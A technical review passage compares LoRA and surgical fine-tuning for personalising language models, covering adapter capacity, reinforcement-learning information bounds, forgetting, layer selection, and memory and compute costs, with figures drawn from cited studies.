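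Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found a related difference in how much information MLP and attention adapters store. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Such tokens are unpredictable, so if the adapted model gives a sequence more than chance probability, the adapter must have stored information about it. On a model of 2.2 million weights, an MLP adapter stored 3.06 bits per trained weight, and an attention adapter of nearly equal size stored 2.03. On the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53, though this attention adapter was very sensitive to the learning rate. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP correction changes the vector at the current position directly, whereas an attention correction acts through averages over earlier positions.

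These results favour one type of layer over another, and leave open whether some blocks of the model matter more than others.

### How much can an adapter hold?

Thinking Machines Lab compares the amount of information in the training data with the amount the adapter can store. For supervised examples, the total loss over the first pass is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise the data, usually around 1 bit per token. Earlier work suggested that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and Tan and colleagues measured between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight for most of their LoRA adapters on the small model.

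Suppose a user has written 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each. At one bit per token, they contain at most about 200,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights and can store about 6 million bits, so capacity shouldn't be a problem for most individual users.

LoRA's limited capacity can matter in commercial use. Baseten (2025) trained a model to write clinical notes, with about 1,000 output tokens per example. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse than full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above still matched it. The dataset holds roughly 30 million bits. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 4 could store about 24 million bits and rank 8 about 48 million, so for a model of that size, the estimated limit falls between ranks 4 and 8, as it did in the experiment.

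Reinforcement learning should need far less room. With a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, the update from one answer $y$ to a prompt $q$ is

$$G = \hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q).$$

The gradient on the right depends on the model and the answer it generated. Given those, it carries no further information about the reward function $R$, the rule that decides which answers earn a reward. Anything the update reveals about $R$ must come through the single number $\hat{A}$. In the notation of information theory,

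$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\hat{A}),$$

where $I$ is the information that $G$ gives about $R$, and $H(\hat{A})$ is the average number of bits needed to specify $\hat{A}$. If the reward is just right or wrong, that is roughly one bit per answer, however long the answer is.

Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. At about one bit per answer, this provides about 320,000 bits of information, while rank-1 LoRA has 3 million weights and so should have plenty of room. As predicted, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy with rank-1 LoRA as with full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included material that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the model learns during reinforcement learning. They then trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder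 set, and LoRA progressed almost identically to full fine-tuning at every rank they tried.

The bound assumes a policy-gradient method and one reward per answer, where the reward has few possible values. A method that scores every token could convey much more information. The bound covers only information about the reward. Even with enough capacity, a low-rank correction may be unable to express the required change, or training may not find it.

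Tan and colleagues tested what the bound rules out. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised examples and once with GRPO, and both versions reached about 94% accuracy or better. The supervised version stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO version stored about 57. In another task, they planted secret codes as the target answers to a few questions. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none. One code appeared 64 times in the data, but at most 10 of the 1,536 answers the model produced for it during GRPO training were right.

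When the model happens to produce an answer that earns a reward, GRPO reinforces the whole answer, which explains how it stored anything about the additions. The one-bit limit applies to answers that the model wouldn't otherwise give. For instance, GRPO is unlikely to store a user's phone number in an adapter if the model never generates that number.

### Thirteen weights, and some less tidy results

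*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) takes the capacity argument to an extreme. Its method, TinyLoRA, decomposes each frozen matrix into its main directions and trains a very short vector that recombines them through fixed random matrices. Many layers can share the same vector, so the whole adapter can be as small as one number. Reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

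Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, so the one-bit rule would have allowed up to 90,000 bits. Most of that potential information was evidently unnecessary.

Part of the gain from training only 13 numbers may have come from the model learning how to present its answers rather than learning mathematics, since the same Qwen model scores 88% without training in another set-up that Morris and colleagues report. Llama models needed larger adapters, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The gap between small adapters and full fine-tuning was also larger on harder tests. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model specialised for mathematics scored 37.2% untrained, 43.7% with 196 trained numbers, 55.0% with about 100,000 and 59.5% with full fine-tuning.

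Other reinforcement learning results mostly support LoRA, though less often at rank 1. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the original experiments, shows rank-1 LoRA matching full fine-tuning's training reward on SmolLM3-3B over 500 steps. For rewards learned from human preferences, which are closer to what alignment needs, the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model partly on token-by-token feedback, rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition.

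In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the pseudonymous researcher kalomaze found that rank 1 was nearly enough to teach a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to sort names. But ranks 1 and 4 lagged behind ranks 16 and 64 at putting scrambled sentences in order and at mathematics. These runs divided the correction by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$. By Thinking Machines Lab's averaging argument, that gives higher ranks larger steps at the same learning rate, which may partly explain why they learned faster. The low ranks were also still improving when the runs ended.

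A high rank can also hurt performance. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems and found that LoRA collapsed at high ranks, while DoRA peaked at 84.0% at rank 16 and fell to 75.0% at rank 64. The DoRA figures come from one random seed. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse on similar problems after choosing the best learning rate for each rank.

### Learning less and forgetting less

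Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B either by continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, or by fine-tuning on questions and answers. They tested programming on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, and mathematics on GSM8K. The table gives the best score for each method.

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
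| Raw code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

When trained on the raw text, LoRA did clearly worse than full fine-tuning even at rank 256, and the gap grew with more data. Thinking Machines Lab accepts this result and attributes it to LoRA's limited capacity. When trained on questions and answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 256. Lower ranks still did badly on programming, where rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7% after four passes through the data.

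Limited capacity doesn't easily explain the result for rank 64. The programming set has 73 million tokens, or perhaps 73 million bits by the rule of thumb of one bit per token. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model holds about 80 million bits, and rank 64 should hold four times that. Either the rule of thumb fails for code, or a low-rank adapter can have enough capacity and still learn slowly. On Tülu 2, a broader mixture of instructions, Biderman and colleagues found that even low ranks matched full fine-tuning.

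They also measured forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training, by averaging scores on three benchmarks of common sense and general science. After training on the raw code, the LoRA model scored 61.7% and the fully fine-tuned one 54.5%. After training on the programming questions, LoRA at rank 64 scored 50.9% and full fine-tuning 41.4%. After training on mathematics, the differences were under one point. At rank 256, LoRA learned the programming questions as well as full fine-tuning and still forgot less, so its lower forgetting there was not simply a result of learning less. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

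Biderman and colleagues analysed how full fine-tuning on raw code changed each matrix, to see whether a low-rank correction could imitate it. Capturing 90% of the variation in that change took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than LoRA normally uses. They note two reasons why this doesn't prove that LoRA must fail: full fine-tuning may find a high-rank solution where a low-rank one would have worked, and adding slight random noise to a matrix produces a similar pattern.

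Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, think the limitation is real when a model has to learn a procedure. They trained models to guide a customer through branching procedures, such as booking a trip or making an insurance claim, using a few thousand example conversations for each. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5. On the travel task, full fine-tuning scored 4.11 for carrying out the procedure correctly, while LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54 at ranks from 16 to 128. On insurance claims, the most complicated procedure, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and LoRA scored 2.10 at rank 128. LoRA came much closer on technical support, scoring 4.14 to full fine-tuning's 4.50.

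Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, which is the main weakness of their experiment. They argue that a different rate wouldn't have helped, since the loss on unseen conversations had stopped falling by the third pass, but it could equally have stopped early because the rate was too high. They also set $\alpha = 2r$, which tends to make the steps larger at higher ranks, and the highest rank scored worst on the travel task.

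Even so, their results suggest that loss can be a poor way to compare methods. On the travel task, rank-32 LoRA had a lower loss on unseen conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89) but followed the procedure much less well. The same caution applies to Thinking Machines Lab's supervised results, which are measured by loss. O'Neill and colleagues did find that lower loss went with better judged quality, but only among runs that used the same model, dataset and method.

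Something similar can happen with personal data. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) trained a separate rank-16 DoRA adapter for each of 150 people on the web pages that person had visited. Each adapter predicted unseen pages from that person's history better than pages from other people's. But after correcting for a bias towards common phrases, the researchers found that the adapters didn't make the model choose the matching person's answers more often on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

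### Intruder dimensions

Two models can also perform equally well and have quite different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared them using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each part has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strong parts that pretraining had produced. LoRA often added strong new ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a direction $y$ in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it is unlike every corresponding direction $x_i$ in the original:

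$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon .$$

Even with thresholds $\epsilon$ of 0.6 to 0.9, the ten strongest directions in fully fine-tuned matrices almost never included an intruder. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2048 on mathematics. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that LoRA amplifies directions already present in the pretrained matrix, because a mixture of many weak directions can be unlike any one of them.

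Intruder dimensions seem to cause much of LoRA's forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each weight matrix after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made the forgetting worse.

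Shuttleworth and colleagues confirmed that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. But higher learning rates produced more intruders, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate that trains stably, but choosing a rate only by loss on the new task could damage the model's other abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA lost a substantial amount of earlier ability, and that penalising departures from the original model during training recovered about four percentage points.

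Training a model repeatedly with LoRA is even riskier. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the small model RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Each round added more intruder dimensions. Performance on earlier tasks fell much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks forgot the most. A provider that updates a user's adapter every month should therefore probably retrain it from the original frozen model each time, on both old and new data, instead of merging each month's changes into the last version.

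## How does surgical fine-tuning work?

Where LoRA restricts the form of a change, surgical fine-tuning restricts its location. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, gave the method its name and studied it in image classifiers. They write a network with $n$ layers as

$$f(x) = f_n(\cdots f_2(f_1(x))\cdots),$$

where layer $f_i$ has weights $\theta_i$. One then chooses a set $S$ of layers and solves

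$$\min_{\theta_i,\; i \in S} \hat L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n).$$

Here $\hat L_{\text{tgt}}$ is the average loss on the new examples, and every layer outside $S$ keeps its pretrained weights. If $S$ contains all the layers, this is full fine-tuning. If $S = \{n\}$, it is the old practice of training only the last layer, on the assumption that earlier layers have learned features useful everywhere. Lee and colleagues also tried the reverse, training early or middle layers and freezing the later ones. They normally made $S$ a small contiguous group of layers.

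*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) uses "surgical fine-tuning" in a second, newer sense, to mean a LoRA update that changes one behaviour and leaves the others alone, whichever parts of the model it modifies.

### Three kinds of shift

Lee and colleagues studied distribution shift, which occurs when a classifier is applied to data that differ from its training data. They trained each network on a large source dataset and then fine-tuned it on a small target dataset. Most of the networks were ResNets, which pass an image through three or four blocks of layers and then a final layer that picks the class. The researchers fine-tuned only one block at a time, tried three learning rates for each, and compared the results with full fine-tuning.

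The shifts fall into three groups, according to what changes between the source and target data. In an input-level shift, the images show the same things but look different, for example because of blur or noise. In a feature-level shift, the classes are the same but contain different members, so the "vegetables" in the target data are different vegetables. In an output-level shift, the images stay the same but the link between what they show and the right label changes. The simplest case is CIFAR-Flip, which reverses the numbering of ten classes, so that class 0 becomes class 9. In the other two output-level datasets, the source data contain a misleading correlation that the target data lack. In Waterbirds, for instance, nearly all the water birds in the source data appear against water, while the target data show water birds and land birds equally often on water and land backgrounds.

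| Target data | Kind of shift | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C (corrupted images) | Input | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | Input | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 (new kinds of animal) | Feature | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 (new kinds of object) | Feature | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip (reversed labels) | Output | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
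| Waterbirds | Output | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | Output | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The best block to tune was the first one for input-level shifts, a middle one for feature-level shifts and the last layer for output-level shifts. Some of the gains over full fine-tuning are small, and the one on Living-17 is within the noise. Surgical fine-tuning also got several attempts, one for each block, while full fine-tuning got only one. The extra attempts could explain a gain of half a point, but they are unlikely to explain the eight-point gain on the reversed labels or the consistent link between the kind of shift and the best block.

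Two other datasets contain naturally occurring shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the images differ mainly in lighting and processing. Tuning only the first layer of a vision transformer (a transformer that reads patches of an image) on 100 images from a new hospital gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning. FMoW contains satellite images, and the model has to identify the type of building or land use. With 62 training images from Africa, one per class, tuning the last three blocks gave 44.9% accuracy, compared with 39.8% for tuning the first three blocks and 38.9% for full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues regard this regional shift as close to a feature-level shift, because buildings differ in shape and spacing between regions.

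### Why the right layer depends on the change

A network with two layers is enough to show why location matters. Let

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx),$$

where the matrix $B$ is the first layer, the vector $v$ is the last layer, and $\phi$ replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose the pretrained network fits the source data perfectly.

Now distort every input, so that the network receives $Ax$ in place of $x$, while the right answer stays the same. If the matrix $A$ is invertible, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the distortion, because

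$$BA^{-1}(Ax) = Bx.$$

The last layer then receives exactly the same numbers as before. According to Lee and colleagues, changes in brightness and some kinds of blur have this form.

Changing only the last layer may not be enough, because the first layer can destroy information that the last one needs. If $B$ is the identity matrix and $v = (1, 1)$, the input $(2, 3)$ gives 5. If the distortion reverses the signs, the input becomes $(-2, -3)$, $\phi$ turns both numbers into zeros, and the output is 0 whatever $v$ is. Changing $B$ to minus the identity makes the output 5 again.

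The opposite happens when the inputs stay the same and every right answer is multiplied by some number $t$. Replacing $v$ with $tv$ solves this. But if $t = -1$, the network in the example has to output $-5$, which no choice of $B$ can achieve while $v$ stays at $(1, 1)$, because $\phi$ is never negative.

Lee and colleagues also tested the idea by adding noise to the weights of one block in a trained ResNet, then trying to repair the network by training each block separately with the others frozen. When the noise was in the first block, training that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for full fine-tuning and only 33.7% for training the last layer. When the noise was in a later block, full fine-tuning did almost as well as training the damaged block.

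### How full fine-tuning can forget

Tuning the wrong layer can fail for these reasons, but full fine-tuning also tunes the right one. Its disadvantage is that it can change layers that were already correct. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen in a two-layer network without $\phi$, when the target data mix familiar inputs with inputs in new directions. Their theorem applies when there are enough examples to cover the new directions but too few to cover all the old ones. Then training only the first layer reaches zero loss on the target distribution with high probability, and full fine-tuning never reaches it.

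A small example shows the mechanism. Let the network compute

$$f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3),$$

with $v = 1$ and $b = (1, 1, 0)$ after pretraining on inputs where $x_3$ was always zero. The true rule is $x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3$, so the network is right about everything it has seen. The target data contain two examples: $(1, 0, 0)$ with the answer 1, and $(0, 0, 1)$ with the answer 3.

If only $b$ can change, training raises $b_3$ to 3 and leaves the other entries alone, which makes the network correct on every input. If $v$ can also change, training raises both $b_3$ and $v$ to fit the second example, and lowers $b_1$ to keep the first one correct. $b_2$ doesn't change, because $x_2$ is zero in both examples. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2 - b_2^2 - b_3^2$ constant, and solving for the end point gives $v = \sqrt[4]{10} \approx 1.78$. The network now fits both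 training examples, but its output for $(0, 1, 0)$ has risen from 1 to about 1.78.

This error does not appear in the training loss. A third example with $x_2 = 1$ would have prevented it, so the cause is too little data. Low-rank LoRA would not necessarily prevent it, because a rank-1 correction to each layer can change $v$ in the same way.

Forgetting becomes more serious when updates accumulate. Lee and colleagues adapted a model to unlabelled images one at a time, training it to make confident and consistent predictions on altered copies of each image. Without adaptation, the model's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images was 46.5%. When updates carried over between images, training all the weights reduced accuracy to 1.8%, while training only the first block raised it to 49.0%. When the researchers reset the model after each image, training all the weights was slightly better than training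 only the first block, at 47.8% against 46.7%. This would matter for an assistant that learns continually from its user, though it would normally have some feedback.

### Choosing layers automatically

In most real cases, nobody knows in advance which blocks need to change. The reliable solution is to fine-tune each block separately and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, which is how Lee and colleagues got the best-block figures in the table. This takes one training run per block. A language model with 32 blocks has 528 possible groups of consecutive blocks, and a single user may not have enough data to compare even a few of them reliably.

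Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that could guide the choice within a single run. The better of the two they tried is the relative gradient norm:

$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2},$$

where $\theta$ is one layer's weights and $g$ is their gradient. Dividing by the size of the weights makes layers of different sizes comparable. A layer with a weight norm of 100 and a gradient norm of 2 gets 0.02, while one with norms of 10 and 1 gets 0.1 and so ranks higher, despite its smaller gradient. In each pass through the data, the method scales these values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result. Layers with a low value therefore train slowly, and the method doesn't need a fixed set $S$.

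The other measure is a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the square of the average gradient by the gradient's variance. A low ratio suggests that the gradient is mostly noise and would distort what the layer has learned, so the method freezes layers below a threshold. This method did worse than full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets in the table, and it scored only 17.3% on the reversed labels.

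The relative gradient norm matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, and it gave the most weight to the damaged block in the experiment with added noise. But it did worse than tuning only the best single block on six of the seven datasets. It scored 87.7% against 93.8% on the reversed labels, and 82.2% against 86.2% on CelebA.

Lee and colleagues don't establish what causes this gap. One likely cause is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, not how well the model will work on new data after training. When every label is wrong, for example, changes at many depths could reduce the loss at first, even though only the last layer needs to change. The method also lets unsuitable layers change slightly, while the best-block approach freezes them completely.

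Gradient-based selection is also used with language models. *Aletheia* (2026), for instance, ranks layers by gradient size and applies LoRA only to the top half.

### When does the advantage shrink?

The advantage of surgical fine-tuning depends on having little data. On corrupted images, tuning the first block helped even with one training image per class, but full fine-tuning caught up as the number of images grew. Lee and colleagues expect a larger $S$ to be better when target data are plentiful. This may not matter much for personalisation, where data are usually scarce.

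The choice of optimiser also matters. The hospital and satellite results above come from plain stochastic gradient descent, but people usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam. With AdamW, the advantage of tuning only the first layer on the hospital images fell from 3.3 points to 0.5. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning became unstable and dropped to 29.2%, below the untuned model's 41.7%, while tuning the last three blocks gave 46.1%. In a larger vision transformer, the two methods performed about equally, with 52.9% for full fine-tuning and 52.4% for the last three blocks. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) found that freezing the embedding layer greatly improved training with plain gradient descent. Some of the benefit of surgical fine-tuning may therefore come from protecting sensitive layers from a badly suited optimiser, and have little to do with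 the kind of shift.

The best layers to tune also depend on how the model was pretrained. *Revisiting Fine-Tuning Strategies for Self-supervised Medical Imaging Analysis* (2023) compared two 12-layer vision transformers. Tuning layers 4 to 6 worked best for the model pretrained to recognise different views of the same image, while tuning layers 7 to 9 worked best for the one pretrained to fill in missing parts of an image. This held across several datasets, so the kind of shift can't be the only factor in choosing which layers to tune.

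### Tests on language models

In language models, the clearest parallel to an output-level shift is answering in the wrong language. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-3-32B, which often answers in English when the instructions are in English and the question is in another language. They decoded the model's intermediate vectors into words and found that the intended language overtook English only in the last layers. They then trained just the last two layers, about 1.5 billion weights. On mathematics problems with mixed-language prompts, this raised the share of answers in the right language from 6.8% to 98.6%, compared with 95.0% for full fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 84.6%, compared with 87.0% for full fine-tuning.

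Tamo and colleagues also trained randomly chosen layers, and accuracy fell to zero. They take this as evidence that the choice of layers is crucial. But full fine-tuning also changes those layers without this drop in accuracy, so the training settings may have been wrong for the random group. The comparison with full fine-tuning is better evidence that the choice of layers matters.

For reasoning tasks, the middle layers seem to matter more. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to different parts of OLMo2-7B and tested the results on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Training the middle layers gave a score of 37.5%, training every layer gave 28%, and training only the top or bottom fifth did poorly. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning changes the top layers most, so how much a layer changes during training is apparently a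 poor guide to how useful it is to train. The gap between the middle-layer and all-layer scores may be partly due to the all-layer run's settings, since LoRA is very sensitive to its learning rate.

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, divide a language model into early layers that interpret the text, middle layers that reason, and late layers that put the answer into words. To find the stage that matters most for a task, they store one stage's weights at low precision and measure how much accuracy falls, then do the reverse. For Llama-3-8B, this method selected the middle layers on three logic datasets and the first two layers on GSM8K. LoRA on those two layers scored 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for LoRA on every layer.

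The same procedure was not very selective on Qwen2-7B. It chose 23 of the 28 layers for GSM8K, and fine-tuning them lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 75.8%. The diagnosis is also fragile, since keeping only the early layers of Llama at full precision gave 63.4% on GSM8K and keeping only the late ones gave 63.3%. Even so, the results suggest that two models can need changes in different layers for the same task.

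Some tests suggest that the choice of layers matters less in language models than in image classifiers. In *Exploring Selective Layer Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models on data held by many separate owners, each of whom updated only one or two layers. With an image model on CIFAR-10, training one layer near the output gave 93.1%, while training one near the input gave 27.4%. With LLaMA-2-7B on question answering, the same two choices gave 63.9% and 64.2%, and choosing layers by relative gradient norm gave 63.7%. Full fine-tuning reached only 66.0%, so training any layer may have had little room to improve results on these questions.

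Training a well-chosen set of layers can also work better than training a random set, but still much worse than training them all. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) applied LoRA to varying numbers of a model's 36 layers, using Chinese instruction data, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. With 12 layers, choosing them based on a short calibration run gave 25% lower perplexity than choosing them at random, and also beat using the first 12 or the last 12. The reported gap of 4.10 between the calibrated and random selections implies a perplexity of about 12.3 for the calibrated one, compared with 5.75 for LoRA on all 36 layers.

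Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023), in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, got more encouraging results with BERT, an older model that classifies text rather than generating it. They used about 100 examples to score each layer by its Fisher information, which is based on the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities. Training only the one to five highest-scoring layers came within five points of full fine-tuning on almost all of their language-understanding tasks, and beat it on two. It did worse on some tasks that involve judging whether one statement follows from another. They suggest that such tasks draw on many layers at once. They did not compare their method with LoRA.

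### Vocabulary, judgement and format

The three kinds of shift seem to have counterparts in a user's preferences. An input-level change would be the user's vocabulary, such as abbreviations, dialect or private names for projects, which the model must interpret correctly before it can help. A feature-level change would be the user's judgement, such as how much financial risk is acceptable or what makes an argument convincing. An output-level change would be the format of the answer, including its length, layout and language. If the pattern from image classifiers carried over, one would train early layers for vocabulary, middle layers for judgement and late layers for format.

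This analogy still needs testing. Tamo and colleagues' results support the part about format, and the work on reasoning gives some indirect support to the part about judgement. The evidence for the part about vocabulary is weaker, because the early layers that helped Llama did so on mathematics problems in ordinary English.

There are also reasons to doubt the analogy. In Lee and colleagues' terms, most preferences are output-level shifts, because the prompt stays the same and a different answer becomes the right one. They show that, in a two-layer network, the last layer can handle a change that applies uniformly to all answers. A preference for short answers might be roughly like that, but a preference for cautious investments applies only to some questions, and the model has to recognise them first. Format preferences may also involve more than the last layer, because a model that gives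 its conclusion in the first sentence has to work it out before it starts to write.

Real users also have several kinds of preference at once, and research on robots suggests that this is a problem for surgical fine-tuning. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. When only one thing changed, the kind of change predicted which part needed the most adjustment in all five models. A change in appearance mainly affected the part that processes images, and a rewording of the instructions mainly affected the language part. On a real robot arm with reworded instructions, a small LoRA adapter concentrated in the late language layers succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning and 7 for a LoRA adapter of about the same size spread over the whole model.

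Adapting only the most affected part worked poorly when several things changed together. In simulation, the largest model succeeded 56.1% of the time with this approach and 62.4% with a LoRA adapter of the same size spread evenly. When an adapter of that size instead gave each part a rank in proportion to its estimated need, success rose to 73.4%, close to the 74.6% of full fine-tuning. If preferences behave the same way, surgical fine-tuning would suit a user who wants one specific change, and LoRA with different ranks in different layers would be better for a user with a mixture of preferences.

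To test the analogy directly, researchers would collect three sets of preference pairs from the same people, one each for vocabulary, judgement and format. They would train the early, middle and late thirds of a model separately on each set, tune the learning rate every time, and compare the results with LoRA on every layer. If the analogy holds, a different third should do best on each set. If the same third did best on all three, or if all the thirds did about equally well, as the top and bottom layers did in Sun and colleagues' LLaMA experiment, there would be little reason to choose layers by the kind of preference.

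## How much does each method save?

Tuning one block sounds cheaper than adding a correction to all 32, but it can mean training more weights. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, makes a convenient example because its dimensions are public. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 32 blocks, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and an MLP width of 14,336. The attention layer has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so $W_K$ and $W_V$ are a quarter the size of $W_Q$ and $W_O$. The MLP layer has three matrices, one more than the standard design. One block therefore contains

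$$\underbrace{2 \times 4096^2 + 2 \times 4096 \times 1024}_{\text{attention: } 41.9 \text{ million}} + \underbrace{3 \times 4096 \times 14336}_{\text{MLP: } 176.2 \text{ million}} \approx 218 \text{ million weights}.$$

The 32 blocks hold 6.98 billion weights. The two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores hold another 1.05 billion, for a total of 8.03 billion.

For LoRA, $d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}$ totals 81,920 across a block's seven matrices, so rank 16 on all 32 blocks gives $16 \times 81{,}920 \times 32 \approx 42$ million trainable parameters. Rank 64 gives 167.8 million, the figure in *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025).

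Tuning one whole block trains 5.2 times as many weights as applying rank-16 LoRA to the entire model. LoRA would need a rank of about 83 to train as many. A single attention head has about 1.05 million query and output weights of its own, so tuning those weights in 40 heads trains as many as the rank-16 adapter contains.

### Training memory

Rajbhandari and colleagues' figure of 16 bytes per trained weight consists of 2 bytes each for the weight and its gradient, and 4 bytes each for a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages. A frozen weight takes only 2 bytes. Before activations, the totals are:

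| Method | Trained weights | Memory for trained weights | Memory for frozen weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8,030 million | 128.5 GB | 0 | 128.5 GB |
| Rank-16 LoRA, all blocks | 42 million | 0.7 GB | 16.1 GB | 16.7 GB |
| One whole block | 218 million | 3.5 GB | 15.6 GB | 19.1 GB |

Both methods cut the memory to about a seventh, and the frozen weights take up most of what is left. Lowering LoRA's rank from 16 to 1 would save only another 0.6 GB. Compressing the frozen weights to 4 bits each, as in QLoRA, would save far more, reducing the totals to about 4.7 GB for LoRA and 7.4 GB for the tuned block.

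Counting activations can reverse the order, so that LoRA on every block needs more memory than tuning only the last block. The gradient for LoRA's matrix $A$ depends on the input $x$, so the training program has to keep the input to every matrix that LoRA corrects, as it does in full fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B, these inputs come to 26,624 numbers per token in each block. For a batch of eight texts of 2,048 tokens, at 2 bytes per number, they take up 27.9 GB over the whole model but only 0.9 GB for the last block. LoRA on every block would then need at least 44.6 GB in total, and tuning the last block about 20 GB. Many programs save only some activations and recompute the rest, which narrows the gap but takes extra time.

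### The cost of passing gradients through frozen layers

Take a square weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and columns, and let $\delta$ again be the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Full fine-tuning does three multiplications of about the same size:

$$\underbrace{Wx}_{N^2} \qquad \underbrace{W^\top \delta}_{N^2} \qquad \underbrace{\delta x^\top}_{N^2}$$

Training an $N \times N$ weight matrix $W$ takes $3N^2$ multiply-adds per token. Computing the output, passing the gradient down to the layer below, and computing the gradient for $W$ take $N^2$ each.

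Freezing $W$ removes only the third multiplication. Thinking Machines Lab works out the cost of LoRA from this. $A$ and $B$ each hold $NR$ numbers, where $R$ is the rank, and each goes through its own three multiplications, so together they add $6NR$. The total is

$$2N^2 + 6NR .$$

With $N = 4096$ and $R = 16$, LoRA uses 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. The saving disappears when $6NR = N^2$, or $R = N/6$, which is a rank of about 683 here. The calculation leaves out the dot products between queries and keys, which can take a lot of compute for long texts.

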